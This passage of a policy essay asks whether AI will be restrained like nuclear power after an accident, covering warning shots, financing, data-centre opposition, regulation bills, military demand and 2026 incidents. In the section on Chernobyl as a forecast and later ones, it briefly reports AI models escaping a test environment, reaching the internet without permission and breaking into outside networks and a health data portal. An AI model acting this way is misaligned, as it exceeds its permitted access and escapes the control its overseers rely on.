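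Several people replied to the essay on LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so a single failure is not overwhelming evidence. Kaj Sotala recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", such as chemical weapons and human cloning. This supports Soares more than his critics, since plenty of people want AI. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had never placed their main hopes in governments. They thought a warning shot might persuade AI companies to take safety more seriously. The nuclear industry offers some support for this, because utilities founded INPO within a year of Three Mile Island.

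Soares may also have judged the test too early. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump preparing to crack down on virology research in 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* referred to "fierce political blowback" against gain-of-function work. Suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan probably contributed, which fits the LessWrong post's argument about blame. But the reaction took years, and Axios suggests that scientific advances may have made a laboratory leak more likely anyway.

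Restraint can also happen without the competence Soares looked for. American reactor projects stopped without a national ban or a treaty, because lenders, state commissions and counties each refused something a project needed. But this kind of restraint is local. South Korea and later China kept building, and a slowdown in one country would not satisfy someone who thinks any developer could cause a catastrophe.

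Another objection is that people may not recognise a warning when it comes. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern's reaction to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug, because nothing terrible happened. Davis-Besse fits this description well, but Three Mile Island does not, because it destroyed a reactor and more than 100,000 people fled. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* suggests that an event is more likely to change minds if it is sudden, unexpected and striking, and comes early enough for people to act.

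Even a shock that everyone notices can speed up a technology. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans responded by spending more on science. The National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An AI accident might likewise convince governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it.

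### Chernobyl as a forecast

The comparison became more common in 2026, as AI systems began to cause incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the internet without permission. An OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal of Australia's public health system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

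Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told *The Guardian* in an interview published on 3 November, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on an energy system that would bring down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period, not necessarily a nuclear accident. Hinton thought the world could recover, and that leaders other than Trump would take notice. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), a report on a second interview that month, places Hinton among those who want to slow AI down.

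Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, said nearly everyone in the field agreed that AI must not have its own "Chernobyl moment". Casper took part remotely in a Beijing conference where American and Chinese researchers warned about uncontrolled AI development. Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish report on the July warning, notes that Casper did not specify what a "Chernobyl moment" for AI would be.

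Hinton and Casper use Chernobyl as a name for a type of disaster more than they draw on its history. Hinton means a disaster bad enough to get leaders' attention, and Casper means one that would destroy public trust for a long time. The real accident got leaders' attention, but they made very different decisions. Italy closed its reactors, while the Soviet Union opened six more in Ukraine. A blackout might also fade from politics faster than Chernobyl did, because it ends when the power returns. Fallout from Chernobyl stayed on the ground in Sweden and still affected how people voted two years later.

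In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science essay from October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies are "hostages of one another", because if one is reckless, the others may feel they have to follow. Bhardwaj recommends that they regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, without waiting for governments. American utilities founded INPO for a similar reason, since an accident at one company's plant could ruin all of them.

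But those utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and have more reason to keep their problems private. INPO also had the support of the industry's insurer and the NRC. At Peach Bottom, it pressed for new executives only after the NRC had shut the plant.

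## Whether AI is exposed like reactors or protected like weapons

Nuclear programmes shrank when someone had the power to stop them, was willing to use it, and could manage without what the programmes produced. By December 2026 many Americans were willing to slow AI down. Some could block a data centre, but hardly anyone could block a model, and few companies or armed forces thought they could manage without AI. AI is only partly exposed to the pressures that stopped reactors, and its military uses look much more like the nuclear programmes that carried on.

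### Private money

Private companies build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine learning models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. Companies fund some of this work with borrowed money. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, financed largely with bonds. If lenders came to see AI as a special risk, as investors did with reactors after Three Mile Island, projects like this would become more expensive or impossible.

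However, the largest AI builders are financially stronger than the utilities were. Microsoft, Google and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, while Public Service Company of New Hampshire relied almost entirely on its local customers when the Seabrook nuclear plant bankrupted it. Companies that sell little except AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are more exposed.

Delay also costs AI companies money in a different way. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 percent to buy chips that will be useful for five years. These figures are only illustrative. A six-week delay before the chips start work then costs:

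Interest = $10 billion × 0.08 × 6/52 ≈ $92 million

Lost useful life = ($10 billion ÷ 5) × 6/52 ≈ $231 million

A reactor can run for forty years or more, so most of the cost of delaying one was interest. Chips become obsolete much sooner, so an idle data centre loses value quickly. But a company that postpones training a new model can use the same chips to run the models it already sells. It suffers the full loss only if the data centre cannot open, for example because it has no electricity supply.

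The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Insurers' caution nearly stopped the first private reactors, until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for accidents. Such caution is less of a threat to AI because a developer doesn't need insurance to release a model. But exclusions leave more of the risk with developers and their customers, so a cautious bank or hospital might buy less AI. AI developers also have no similar cap on liability, so in this respect they are more exposed than reactor owners.

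Whether a lawsuit threatens an AI developer depends largely on how much money the developer has. In September 2025, a few days after announcing $13 billion of new investment, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had no such resources. Several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney.

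Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A more profitable company might have survived the same claims. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The clearest restraint came a year earlier, in November 2025, when the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

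### Who can block a data centre

Like a reactor, a data centre needs land, often water, and neighbours who will put up with it. It also needs a great deal of electricity. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, reported that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

Such victories may not last. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre, and so denied it city water. The developer went ahead with a design that needed much less water. A company can also build in another state and sell its models in the town that turned it away, whereas the owner of Shoreham could not move its reactor. Most local refusals also come before construction, when the developer has spent relatively little, but Suffolk County's was so damaging because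 the reactor was nearly complete.

### Who can block a model

No US federal agency licenses AI models, so a company can train and release one without asking permission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk.

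Congress has several stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main ones. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill most like a reactor's operating licence, because it would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

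None of these proposals is law. President Trump and some of his main allies oppose drastic curbs on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If Congress required approval before release, a company would already have paid for training by the time it applied, much as a utility had paid for its reactor before it got an operating licence. But the company could keep selling its older models while it waited, whereas a utility could not sell power from a reactor until it was licensed.

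Chips may be easier to control than models. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that AI could face a "regulatory ratchet", in which rules keep tightening until a technology is no longer profitable. It notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and that training a leading model takes a lot of expensive computing power, which is easy to track. Critics of a long pause reply that research would move to countries with looser rules, so enforcing a pause would require something like a global police state. AI Impacts answers that centres of innovation are hard to build, and that those destroyed by regulation usually do not reappear abroad.

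American nuclear power, the essay's main example, only partly supports its argument. Orders had collapsed before the rules became much stricter, and South Korea and China kept building reactors after America stopped. But the point about chips does not depend on that history, and it is the best reason to think a government could slow frontier AI if it wanted to.

### Public opinion

Many American voters want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

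AI therefore looks less popular now than nuclear power did just after Three Mile Island, when Americans were about evenly divided over building more reactors. But the poll questions are different, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still want to keep using it, just as most Americans in 1979 wanted to keep the existing reactors open.

French opinion mattered little in the 1970s because protesters had few ways to stop a reactor. American opponents of AI have more, including lawsuits, town councils and state legislatures, but these can be used more easily against data centres and consumer products than against a model in training. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A retreat from AI might therefore be regional, as the retreat from reactors was.

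### Military demand

The US military is trying to use more AI, and faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "AI Acceleration Strategy", which *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) describes as aimed at American dominance in military AI. In August the Defense Department added ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In October, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that Hegseth had since asked Congress for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems.

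Fear of China helps to justify this spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among adversaries and recommends about $1.07 trillion, which it calls the largest annual defence investment in American history in real terms. The AI Now Institute, in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, regards the race with China as a pretext for lowering safety standards. But officials who believe in the race will protect AI even if they are wrong about it.

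Export controls also suggest that governments protect AI like a weapon. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. These rules limit who else can have the technology without stopping either country's own developers from building more of it.

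Secrecy gives military AI some further protection. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relies on records about the military's ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Companies also test models that outsiders cannot examine, so the public usually learns about an unreleased model's faults only if its developer or a journalist reveals them.

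One company's restraint has not stopped the military, because its competitors offered a substitute. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and early in 2026 the government turned against the company. By September the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

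Military funding is less secure than these plans suggest. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) questions whether the budget matches the Pentagon's ambitions. Hegseth wants to get the $50 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, but the Senate committee warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash". The money is also meant more for drones and robots than for the general-purpose models that private investors fund.

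Military demand may protect more of the AI industry than it did of the nuclear industry, because military and civil AI are harder to separate. The Navy's need for submarines did not help American power companies, because the Navy could do without civil power stations. Klyman and Piliero point out that making a bomb requires steps that a civil reactor does not need, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade. No such step separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one. The military's chatbots are also closely related to commercial products. A former senior official quoted by Ornedo called them "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

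If commercial AI developers pulled back, the armed forces would soon fall behind too. This gives the US government a reason to protect AI companies that it never had with electric utilities. It could instead pay for its own models, as it paid for naval reactors, but it would need the same scarce engineers and chips that the companies use.

### Software can be copied and corrected

Reactors were vulnerable partly because safety changes took so long, and interest on loans accumulated in the meantime. An AI developer can often correct a model in weeks and may be able to add a filter or a check in days. Stricter rules would therefore be less likely to bankrupt an AI company, and an accident would be more likely to lead to reform.

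Because software spreads quickly, people may also depend on a model before anyone has written rules for it. Klyman and Piliero recall that ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. By contrast, an operator could not sell any power from a reactor without a licence.

A government cannot easily recall a model once its developer has let people download it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If regulators shut down a leading developer after an accident, people could still use downloadable models nearly as capable as that developer's. They would need chips to run them, and far more to train better ones, so stopping data centres would slow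 progress more than banning a particular model.

### A school, a ship and a drone

Several incidents in 2026 are a small test of these pressures. On 28 February, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir.

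Old records listed the site as a military base, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to detect outdated information, though nobody knows why. One analyst had seen the danger, like the engineers who understood the Davis-Besse incident before Three Mile Island, and had recorded changes at the site from 2019 onwards, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. With more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the attack left little time for further checks.

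Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, which is a safety reform. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, when *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

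In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the military has kept expanding its use of AI. The closest nuclear parallel is the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, though in that case the Navy imposed a strict new safety programme within months.

The second American incident is much less certain. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported on 18 September that the military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to Ynet's summary, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then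 used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found the mistake.

The near-miss is plausible but unconfirmed. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Defense Department told the Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender acknowledged in *The Guardian* on 1 October that no other major outlet had verified the story. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which quotes the Guardian article at length, gives the wrong date in its headline. CNN published its report in September but placed the incident in the spring. The headline's "World War Three" is also a guess about what might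 have followed.

Gebru and Bender complain that the story did not lead lawmakers to call for regulation. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, makes the same complaint and contrasts the lack of response with the alarm over civilian AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models broke into other organisations' networks during testing, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Members of Congress responded with a bill to require an emergency "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting advanced AI development. The possible military disaster drew much less reaction than the companies' incidents, perhaps because the evidence for it was weaker, but also because the military could decline to discuss it.

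Russia, like the United States, is pressing ahead. On 6 July Russian drones guiding themselves with AI attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station, but one went off course and killed three civilians. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, though the civilians were not the intended target. The United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", but neither can stop Russia or any other country from building such weapons.

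### Cyberattacks and company pauses

Civilian AI also caused more visible trouble that autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers used cheap models that anyone can download. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven in the spring. Nobody knows exactly how many involved AI.

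The main response has been to repair software and warn potential victims. The British agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The people under attack are the ones making changes, and the makers of downloadable models cannot withdraw the copies that attackers already have.

AI companies have also held back some of their own models. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI showed restraint in abandoning that version, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its next model was delayed by only weeks.

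Anthropic went somewhat further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

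Both companies showed restraint in these decisions, but they still intend to build more capable models. The decisions also depended on the judgement of the companies' own managers, who could reverse them if a competitor pulled ahead.

The White House response was a safety reform as well. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, making voluntary commitments. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

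Outside auditors might find problems that a company's own staff miss, as INPO's visiting teams did at American reactors. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the Accord gives nobody the power to block a model.

### Reactor, weapon or both

None of these events made a leading developer give up building frontier models. They led to modest reform, short pauses and more building. But they are a weak test, because no civilian AI system has yet caused a disaster that alarmed the whole country for days, as Three Mile Island did. The AI-driven blackout that Geoffrey Hinton predicts would be a much better test.

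People who expect AI to slow down as nuclear power did can argue that it has most of the same weaknesses and just hasn't had its accident yet. Its developers need enormous amounts of private capital, the public already distrusts them, towns can refuse data centres, and bills in Congress would create a federal veto. American nuclear power also looked secure in 1973, when utilities ordered more reactors than ever before.

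AI resembles weapons in that the US government sees it as essential to competing with China. The military buys AI from the same companies that sell it to the public, and the strike on Minab did not slow its adoption. Even if voters dislike AI, the government may protect a leading developer as it would a shipyard that builds warships, rather than leave it exposed to public opposition like a power company.

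A third possibility is that companies pull back from consumer products while frontier and military development continues. Companies that sell chatbots to teenagers face grieving parents, juries and state officials, and other products can usually replace theirs. Character.AI fits this pattern, but it is one small company whose service has found a buyer. Consumer and frontier AI are also hard to separate, because ChatGPT is both a consumer product and a way of paying for more advanced models.

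What happens in the year or two after a serious accident would help to decide between these views:

| | Like reactors | Like weapons | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and insurance | Costs rise even for developers that had no part in the accident | The government replaces lost private money | Costs rise mainly for consumer companies |
| Permission | Regulators or councils keep finished models or data centres idle for a year or more | The government exempts developers from new rules | New rules single out uses such as companion chatbots |
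| Training larger models | Companies cancel projects they have already started | Continues, with more secrecy | Continues |
| Military contracts | Congress cuts them | Grow | Grow |

The evidence as of 2026 best supports a mixed answer, that AI is partly exposed like reactors and partly protected like weapons. The most exposed part may be data centres rather than chatbots. Data centres need lenders, power and local consent, and frontier developers cannot train larger models without them. If a retreat reaches frontier AI, it is more likely to begin with cancelled data centres than with a ban on a model.

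Cancelled data centres would not prove that people had become more cautious, though. American reactor orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, largely because electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. If AI earns less than investors expect, companies may abandon data centres for the same reasons, and people could easily attribute the cancellations to an accident that happened soon afterwards.
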